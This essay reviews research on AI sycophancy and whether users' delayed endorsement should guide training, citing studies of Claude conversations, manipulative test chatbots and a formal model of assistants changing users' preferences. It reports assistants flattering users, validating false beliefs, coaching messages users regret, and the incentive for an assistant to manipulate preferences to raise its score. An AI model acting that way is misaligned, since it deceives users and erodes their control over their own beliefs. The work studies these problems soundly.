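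The argument doesn't apply to users who find out they were misled. A tenant may learn the truth from a housing adviser, for example, and the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues learned it from the researchers. Whether a follow-up survey favours the better assistant therefore depends on how many misled users find out.

Suppose that users later endorse 65% of candid answers. Flattering answers really help 30% of users and mislead the other 70%, who endorse the answer unless they find out:

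apparent endorsement = 30% + 70% × (1 − share who find out)

| Misled users who find out | Apparent endorsement of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| 79% | 45% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 25% | 83% |
| None | 100% |

The 45% in the original novelists' example is consistent with about four in five misled writers finding out. If only half find out, flattering and candid answers look equally good in the survey, and if fewer do, flattering answers look better.

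### What Claude users approved

Some evidence on what users notice comes from real conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of crowdworkers' choices, and three co-authors looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives. They distinguished three kinds of harm. **Reality distortion** makes a person's beliefs about the world less accurate. **Value-judgement distortion** leads a person to judgements of right and wrong, or good and bad, that don't reflect their own values. **Action distortion** leads a person to act against their values, or to let the assistant do so on their behalf.

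In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort their view of reality by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressuring them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that misstates their position.

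A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, sycophancy about minor matters counted as mild, validating questionable beliefs as moderate, and confirming delusions as severe. It also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant wrote. Over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

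The researchers measured how common these conversations are using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%). Reality distortion most often came from Claude sycophantically validating what the user already believed. Claude seldom invented false information.

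Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. The grader found no case of actual value-judgement distortion. A summary of about 50 cases of false belief describes users who cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In about 50 cases where users acted against their values, they had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, and "it wasn't me" was a common complaint.

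The researchers measured approval in a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The approval rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. It was also above 79.8% when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below it when their value judgements or actions appeared to have been distorted.

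We would expect this contrast if people penalise flattery only once they recognise the harm. But it also follows partly from how the grader identified each kind of case. The grader often used regret as the sign that someone's actions or value judgements had gone wrong, but could count a false belief without any regret. Someone who has just written that Claude made them do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low approval in the regretful cases is not independent evidence that people notice such harm.

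Timing may also explain why conversations with potential for distortion received above-average approval. The share of thumbs-up ratings across all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and these conversations became more common over the same months. The researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period, so their approval could have come out as much as four points higher even if users liked them no better than other conversations. The pattern was consistent across subjects, but a comparison within each month would be more convincing.

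Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of an accurate explanation and overlooked the flattery that followed it. Users chose whether to rate, and those with very good or very bad experiences may have done so more often. Users didn't rate an alternative answer to the same question, so the data can't show whether they would have liked a candid reply less.

The researchers could also detect only harm that the user mentioned in the same chat. Someone who approved of a conversation on Monday and learned on Friday that Claude had been wrong about their colleague still counts as satisfied. The study provides good evidence that some people adopt false beliefs, act on them and approve of the conversation at the time. It doesn't show what share of them find out later, which is what matters for a follow-up survey.

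### Whether a preference model filters these answers out

Sharma and his co-authors also tested whether an ordinary preference model would steer an assistant away from such answers. They first had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message, such as a request to confirm a suspicion, that invited a distorting reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew bad replies from a model instructed to give them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and another Claude model labelled the answers that supported a distortion.

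The preference model picked the best of a random group of these answers. Larger groups, up to all 32, gave it more influence over the result. The share of distorting answers among its picks changed little as the groups grew, so its scores neither favoured nor penalised such answers much. The model was a standard one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet choosing by its scores did little to remove distorting answers.

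Users might endorse some of the answers that counted as distorting. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten by one o'clock and had a report due at five asked Claude to "just decide for me". Both answers recommended eating first and then writing the report. The answer that gave firm orders scored 0.838, and the one that handed the decision back scored −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73% of people would prefer the orders. The grader labelled the orders as distorting, but the user may be just as glad of them a month later. The researchers acknowledge that the grader sometimes treated identical advice differently only because one answer added a phrase like "you know best". The prompts were also artificial, so the result doesn't measure how often the problem arises in real use.

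### Whether people recognise sycophantic answers

In a controlled experiment, researchers can check whether people notice sycophancy because they know which answers were sycophantic. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to repair two prediction models, each with four planted errors. The students worked on one model with a chatbot that agreed with their mistaken ideas about the problem, and on the other with a chatbot that corrected those ideas. The chatbots behaved alike when the student had made no mistake.

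With the sycophantic chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed more bad advice and did significantly worse. But they rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable. According to the paper's summary, 71% noticed no difference. Only 24 students took part, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%.

This result is notable because users can check the answer when debugging. The students could measure their prediction model's accuracy at any point. But they couldn't see how accurate it would have been with better advice, and the two tasks were different, so a poor score on one wasn't clear evidence that the chatbot had advised them badly. The same can happen with a business plan or a job application, where a user may know how things turned out but not that the advice was at fault.

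People may notice disagreement more readily than flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first tested how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. At the end, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the most sycophantic one 9%.

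Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, and were also less satisfied with the accurate version. But they rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about the same on respect, satisfaction and trust, despite the large difference between them in the earlier test.

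Participants had little chance to discover that difference, because none of the policy questions had a correct answer. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, which may be why adding more made no difference. More flattery didn't reduce trust in the chatbot in this study, but some participants may have recognised the flattery and not minded. Cheng and colleagues have more direct evidence that sycophantic answers can seem fair. Their participants described the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of written comments on sycophantic answers and 8% of comments on the others.

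Some users notice misleading flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users who discussed the problem detected it. Phrases like "Absolutely phenomenal question" made them suspicious. Some tested ChatGPT by asking for its opinion of work whose quality they already knew, or by pretending to be someone else. Others compared its answer with a book, a web search, another company's model or an earlier version of ChatGPT.

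These users were already suspicious enough to discuss sycophancy, so we can't infer from their methods how many ordinary users detect it. Apart from spotting gushing phrases, they found out by getting information from outside the conversation, which fits the argument about Ana and Ben. Gushing praise seems easier to notice than quiet agreement with a mistake. That would help explain why the public noticed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days, while most of Bo's students didn't notice it in a chatbot that agreed with their errors without gushing.

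### Warnings and debriefings

If users don't notice sycophancy, a company could warn them about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings with 2,610 people. Each discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The simplest banner said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

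The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to use the chatbot again by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The stronger warning also lowered the quality rating by 0.14. So a warning can slightly lower an immediate rating, but most of the approval remains.

The warnings didn't reliably change participants' belief that they had been in the right, or their willingness to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it flatters them. Participants also felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without. The data don't quite support the paper's title, though, because the results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in participants' belief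 that they were right, more than the 0.15 the researchers had decided in advance would be worth detecting.

A general warning also doesn't identify which answers a user should distrust. Every participant in this experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell whether the labels would have lowered ratings of sound advice just as much. If so, a developer that showed the labels to everyone would get lower ratings without learning more about which answers helped.

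Telling people what was wrong with a particular conversation has a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. The chatbot could use 17 manipulative tactics, one of which was flattery. After its third reply, about half the participants began to see labels identifying the tactics and hidden aims in its messages.

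Participants who saw no labels moved 15.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw labels. The group without labels also rated its advice as less biased (4.30 out of 7, compared with 5.55). The researchers then told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell more among participants who had seen no labels. In written comments, those participants more often said they had learned something new, while the other group more often said their suspicions had been right.

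Many participants had therefore approved of advice they thought less of once they knew its purpose. But learning that someone has manipulated you is a strong reason to lower a rating, even if part of the advice was good. By the end, both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less. Smith and colleagues didn't include a helpful chatbot whose users received an equally damning explanation, so we can't tell from the size of the fall in ratings how much of the original approval was undeserved. People might also forgive flattery that results from training on thumbs ratings more easily than a deliberate plan to harm them.

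A company that wanted to tell users which of its answers had flattered them would find these labels hard to reproduce in a real product. The labels were accurate because the chatbot recorded the tactic it planned to use before it wrote each message. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an automatic classifier agreed with them hardly better than chance.

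### An experiment to measure how many find out

None of these studies followed users long enough to see how many discover on their own that an assistant misled them. A longer experiment could measure this by telling some users the truth and leaving others to discover it. Researchers would recruit people whose questions an independent expert can check, such as whether a manuscript is ready for literary agents or whether a tenant is entitled to her deposit. They would randomly give each person a flattering or a candid answer and collect an immediate rating.

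Three months later, the researchers would give the expert's assessment to a random half of each group. The expert wouldn't know which answer each person had received. Everyone would then answer the same questions, including whether they would want the same advice again and whether anything they had learned since receiving it made them doubt it. Afterwards, the researchers would give the assessment to everyone else. They would have to exclude urgent medical questions and irreversible decisions, because some participants would spend three months believing a flattering answer.

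Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that 90% of misled users find out on their own. The expert's assessment would then lower endorsement of flattering answers only from 37% to 30%, and an ordinary follow-up question would be nearly as good. If only 10% find out, the assessment would lower endorsement from 93% to 30%, and a developer that relied on ordinary follow-up questions would be rewarding flattery.

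The candid answers provide the comparison that the debriefing experiment lacked. Users may endorse even good advice less after a critical report, because disappointed people look for someone to blame. If endorsement fell by 5 points for candid answers and by 40 for flattering ones, the researchers could attribute the extra 35 points to users not knowing that the praise was undeserved.

Detecting an extra fall of 10 percentage points would take about 730 replies in each of the four groups, or about 2,900 in all, assuming the same error rates as in the earlier calculations and about 65% endorsement in the other groups. If 67% of participants replied, as in the breakup trial's first follow-up, the researchers would need about 4,400 participants.

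The experiment would be hardest to run on questions about quarrels and relationships, where sycophancy is common and no expert can look up the answer. The closest equivalent to the editor's report would be the other person's account of what happened, which the researchers could collect only if both people agreed to take part. Couples and friends who agree to that are probably on better terms than most people who ask an assistant about a quarrel, so the result might overstate how often users find out that flattery misled them.

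## Whether the later verdict deserves more authority

Users who find out how flattering advice turned out may still not be neutral judges of it. By the time they are asked about it again, they have usually acted on the advice or ignored it, lived with the result, and perhaps come to want different things. They know more than they did when they gave a thumbs-up, but the advice and its consequences have also changed them. People who disagree about whether to trust the later verdict differ in whether they stress the extra information or the change.

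Suppose a user named Ruth has an old friend, Dana, who cancels their holiday the day before they leave. An assistant agrees with Ruth that Dana has never respected her, and encourages her to end the friendship. She does, and a year later she tells a researcher that she is glad. She may have learned that Dana treats all her friends this way. But a survey would record the same answer if she had instead got used to life without Dana, or persuaded herself that she couldn't have been wrong.

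### Looking back on a choice

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Leon Festinger explained this by **cognitive dissonance**, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict, such as "I am a loyal friend" and "I dropped Dana over a holiday". Ruth can ease the discomfort by deciding that Dana deserved it. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each choose one of two to keep, then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one.

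Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of this change could appear even if people's opinions stayed the same, because ratings are imprecise. A woman who gives a toaster and a radio the same score and then picks the toaster probably liked it slightly more all along, and her second rating is likely to show this. Later experiments that controlled for this have generally still found that choosing changes what people like.

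Dissonance would make Ruth more likely to endorse the advice because she followed it. The same is true of good advice, but dissonance can still favour flattery, because flattering answers often recommend what the user already wanted to do, which makes them easier to follow. A user who ignored candid advice can also justify herself by deciding that it was wrong. Suppose 60% of users would endorse each kind of answer if they judged it impartially, and that following the advice raises this figure by ten percentage points while ignoring it lowers it by ten. If 80% follow the flattering answer and 50% follow the candid one, 66% will endorse the flattering answer and 60% the candid one.

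Memory can bias people in the same direction. In one experiment in *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), 172 students chose between two imaginary roommates, each with five good features and five bad ones. One was quiet when others were studying but often passed out drunk at parties. After a five-minute questionnaire, the students saw these features mixed with new ones and had to say which roommate each belonged to. They tended to credit good features to the roommate they had picked, including ones that had belonged to neither. They also tended to assign bad features to the other roommate, though this bias was weaker. The overall bias was 0.44 standard deviations, and between 0.22 and 0.35 in the other four tests.

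This is **choice-supportive memory**, and it would lead Ruth to remember more of Dana's cancelled plans and fewer of her kindnesses. It less clearly applies to people who took someone else's advice. *Remembering chosen and assigned options* reports no such bias when researchers assigned people an option. But in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel told some participants that an option had been picked in their best interest based on their personality, which is close to what a personalised assistant does. These participants showed the same kind of memory pattern as people who had chosen freely.

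**Hindsight bias** is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested this by having people read a short account of an event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Some were first told which outcome had occurred, often falsely. People who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

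In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had heard the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. The increase was still 9.2 points, so a developer can't remove the bias by adding "judge the advice by what you knew then" to its survey. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replication attempts, lists a successful replication of the second experiment with 890 people and two failed replications of the study. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings.

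How hindsight bias changes a follow-up answer depends on what happened. If Tom's café fails, the failure will seem obvious in retrospect, and he will blame the assistant for praising his plan. That makes him less likely to endorse flattery, but he would also judge sensible encouragement too harshly if it ended badly. If the café succeeds, the praise will look perceptive. The bias can also lead users to undervalue candid advice, since a user who received an accurate warning may believe he knew it all along. Outcome bias can add to each of these effects.

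### Preferences that an assistant can change

These distortions affect how people remember and assess the past. But Ruth could remember everything correctly and still have different values than she did when she asked for advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a mathematical framework for this case.

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. The standard version assumes the reward function never changes.

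Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Different values of θ give different reward functions. The assistant's action *a* in situation *s* can now change both the situation and the person:

probability of what comes next = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for the step, as judged by a person in state θ = R_θ(s, a, s′)

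The developer then has to decide which θ should score each step. Over H steps, the main options are:

score by initial preferences = Σ R_θ₀(step t)

score by current preferences = Σ R_θₜ(step t)

score by final preferences = Σ R_θ_H(step t)

If one policy were best under every θ the person could reach, the choice wouldn't matter. Carroll and colleagues call a problem **normatively ambiguous** when no such policy exists.

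Ruth's case is normatively ambiguous. Suppose that her feelings about a month of her life, on an invented scale, are as follows:

| | Ruth's starting preferences | Ruth's changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A month with Dana as a friend | 2 | −2 |
| A month without Dana | −3 | 4 |

If the assistant helps the two make up, they stay friends for the year and Ruth's preferences don't change. If it encourages her to end the friendship, she misses Dana for three months and then comes to prefer life without her. The totals for the year are:

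| Scored by | Making up | Ending the friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 24 | −36 |
| Current preferences | 24 | 27 |
| Final preferences | 24 | 48 |

Asking Ruth after a year whether she is glad means scoring by her final preferences, which favour ending the friendship by a wide margin. Adding up how she felt each month also favours ending it, but by a narrow margin, and only her initial preferences favour making up.

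The developer can't assume that initial preferences give the right score, because the mathematics alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose Dana had been mocking Ruth and borrowing money from her for years, and Ruth had wanted to keep Dana out of habit and fear of being alone. The figures could be the same, yet most people would now think the later Ruth was the better judge. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that the story behind the numbers can change our view of whether an influence was acceptable.

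### How each way of scoring goes wrong

Scoring by final preferences gives an assistant the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores any objections they had along the way. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human choices, in which people judge answers after reading them. An answer can change the reader's mind before they rate it, for instance through flattery or a show of authority, and so get a higher rating. A follow-up after a year gives the assistant's influence much longer to work before the user gives a verdict.

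Scoring each step by the user's current preferences can reward the same kind of influence. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. Showing them to him loses the assistant 100 points at the first step, while he still objects, and earns it 100 at each later step. From the third step onwards, the assistant has a higher total score if it converts him, because the later gains outweigh the penalty for his early objection.

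Initial preferences have the opposite fault, which the paper calls lock-in. If Bob is already a believer when training starts, the assistant will try to keep him one, and will even bring him back if he begins to doubt. Asking him again periodically may not help, because if the assistant has kept him a believer, he will say he still believes. Relying on initial preferences can also reward an assistant for changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

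Waiting longer before asking doesn't solve the problem. Liang and colleagues showed that an evaluator who sees further ahead can compare answers more accurately, but their argument assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple model in which an assistant can permanently change a person's preferences. They prove that if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, and the assistant is scored by the person's preferences at the time, then over a long enough period its best policy is to change the person. Very short periods are also risky. Misleading headlines get clicks today but reduce trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will keep producing them.

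The paper compares eight objectives. One scores each step by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. This would let Ruth outgrow the friendship in her own time, but the assistant would get no credit for helping her see something she would have missed. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could reach. Encouraging Ruth to drop Dana fails this test because her starting preferences reject it. Suggesting that she ask Dana why she cancelled might pass. In many cases, though, only doing nothing would pass, so the assistant could give no advice and wouldn't be much use.

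Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They use deliberately simple examples and assume that the developer knows every preference and how it will change. The examples show that each kind of score can fail, but not how often assistants change people's values in practice.

### Whom people ask after a week of advice

Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment on relationship advice gives some evidence that regular use can change people's attitudes. Participants used an assistant that kept no information between sessions, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a profile of the user drawn from a questionnaire. Before and after the five days, they rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would be asking for personal advice from a friend, an acquaintance, an expert such as a therapist, or a chatbot.

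In the first two groups, people became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose assistant had a questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. After adjusting for starting answers, they ended 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the group whose assistant kept no information. The difference for friends, 0.25 points, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant using a file of personal data seems more like a machine and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person, but they did not test this explanation.

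By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any of the human sources. In the group without personalisation, the adjusted gap was 0.62 points for friends and 1.26 for acquaintances. The questions about people were the same in both surveys, but the first survey asked about chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, while the final one asked about the particular chatbot participants had been using. A rise in comfort with the chatbot might therefore partly reflect the change in wording.

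The larger uncertainty is how a week of AI advice compares with none, because every participant used an assistant. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might have made people warier of their friends even without AI. The random assignment shows only that the assistant's design made some difference. The researchers also didn't observe whom participants actually asked for advice afterwards. Their questions about regret concerned sharing personal information, so we don't know from this study whether people still endorsed the advice itself.

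If the fall is real and lasts, it weakens the case for trusting later verdicts. Friends are among the people most likely to tell Ruth that she was unfair to Dana. An assistant that makes her less inclined to ask them would influence her decision and then reduce her chances of hearing a different view before the survey arrives.

### What it means to endorse something

Philosophers have tried to say which of a person's wishes carry authority, and their answers suggest different follow-up questions.

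In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. One of his examples is an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against the desire he identifies with. A user who asks every night whether an ex-partner still loves her may be in a similar position, enjoying the reassurance but wishing she didn't need it. On this view, the follow-up should include the question "Do you want to be someone who turns to the assistant for this?" as well as one about whether the answers helped.

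Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so the fact that it is about other desires doesn't explain why it should have more authority. An assistant can also influence second-order desires. If Ruth's assistant spent a year praising her for refusing to put up with people who let her down, she may now be proud of wanting to avoid Dana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework captures people's wishes about being influenced only indirectly, and suggest that stating those wishes explicitly could help separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence.

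Peter Railton instead defined a person's good in 1986 as what that person "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Murphy 1999). Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

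The informed self is choosing for someone who lacks her knowledge. If Ruth knew exactly why Dana had cancelled, she would have no need to ask her, but she might still want her uninformed self to ask before ending the friendship. A survey's follow-up question should therefore be "What would you have wanted your earlier self to do, given what she knew?" A user who is happy with how things turned out could still answer that her earlier self should have waited.

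Connie Rosati doubted that any informed self could do this job. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995), she describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in what each possible life would be like for the person living it. But living a life changes the person. Ruth may come to notice and care about different things with Dana than without her, and from within one life she may find it hard to appreciate what makes the other feel worthwhile. Giving her more facts doesn't make her a neutral judge of the two lives.

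As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati also challenges the authority of the fully informed self, arguing that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. If full information would turn Ruth into someone she wouldn't recognise or admire, it isn't clear why she should take that person's advice. A developer who accepts this objection should treat a well-informed later answer as one person's view of another, and ask the user, "Would your reasons have made sense to you when you first asked?"

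Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the informed self by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motivations. Ruth's hope of being a forgiving friend would then help determine what her informed self wanted for her. Loeb (1995) thinks philosophers should abandon the approach, partly because it depends on what information would cause someone to want, and that can vary with how the information is presented. Ruth might react differently to the same facts about Dana in a list of dates and in a letter from Dana herself, so the way a survey informs users before questioning them also influences their answers.

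L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person making them. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Having a child can do both, so people can't know beforehand what it will be like for them. Paul argues that they can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would value most. In her view, they can instead decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

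On Paul's account, asking a new parent whether she is glad she had a child is a poor test of the advice that led her there, because becoming a parent may have created the values she now judges by. The wishes she recorded beforehand are no better a test, since she didn't yet know what she was judging. A developer could instead ask, "Did the answer make clear that this choice might change what matters to you?" This tests whether the assistant helped her choose knowingly, and she can say yes whether or not she likes the result.

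### Making later answers more trustworthy

A developer can reduce several of these problems by recording the user's goals and expectations before the assistant advises them. Ruth might write that she wants to feel respected, that she hopes to still be friends with Dana in a year, and that she puts the chance of that at 60%. A written estimate is more reliable than a remembered one. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and were later asked to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened.

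But Ruth may write down her goals while she is furious, and holding her to them for a year would repeat the mistake of scoring by initial preferences. Her written goals are more useful for showing that she has changed her mind than for deciding whether she should have. The researcher can show them to her and ask why she changed it. "I found out that Dana had lied to me about money" would be a much better reason to trust her new verdict than "I suppose I just stopped missing her".

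Asking users at several times can show when their verdicts changed. Suppose 50% of users who ended a friendship are glad after a month, 70% after six months and 85% after a year. If the increase comes mostly from people who learned something new about the friend, the later figures deserve more weight. If it is just as large among people who learned nothing new, habit and self-justification become more likely explanations, although some of those users may have thought harder about the decision.

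Showing users the evidence before asking for their later verdict helps with faulty memory. The follow-up can include the assistant's original answer, what the user wrote about the friend at the time and, if the friend agrees, the friend's account. The record has to be accurate and complete. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely told people that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and people's memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. A company's summary saying that Ruth "decided to put herself first" could influence her answer in a similar way. Even a perfect record would not reverse the change in her values.

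The most informative reply is to compare people who received different advice. For quarrels like Ruth's, a developer could randomly suggest either a few weeks' distance or a conversation with the friend, since both are reasonable advice. A year later, it would show both answers to everyone and ask which they would rather have received. These are two invented results:

| Advice received | Result A: would rather have been told to talk | Result B: would rather have been told to talk |
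|---|---|---|
| Keep your distance | 20% | 70% |
| Talk to your friend | 80% | 80% |

In result A, most people in each group prefer the advice they got, so their verdicts mainly reflect which answer they received. Asking people only whether they were glad of the advice would show 80% satisfaction with both answers and would not reveal this. In result B, the advice still has some influence, but most people in both groups would rather have been told to talk. Loyalty to their own choice can't explain that agreement, because most of those told to keep their distance reject that advice.

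### What evidence could settle

The dispute about later verdicts is partly factual, and experiments like this could resolve that part. Developers would have good reason to train on later endorsement if result B were common for personal questions and showing people an accurate record made the two groups agree more. Result A would mean an assistant could earn endorsement for almost any advice people followed. The answer may differ by subject. Writers might agree about candid criticism whatever they were first told, while people who ended or kept a friendship might not.

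The case is harder if result A persists after everyone has seen the evidence, remembers it correctly and can explain their reasons. Both groups are then content, even though the people who talked still have their friends and the people who kept their distance don't, and neither group is making a mistake. More surveys would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't show which preferences should count.

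One response is to give some weight to each set of preferences. In Ruth's example, if her starting preferences have weight *w* and her changed preferences have the rest, the totals for the year are:

making up = 24w − 24(1 − w)

ending the friendship = −36w + 48(1 − w)

Making up scores higher than ending the friendship when *w* is above about 55%, and lower when it is below. Research could supply every other number in the calculation, but someone has to choose *w*. A developer that trains only on what Ruth says after a year gives no weight to her view when she asked for advice.
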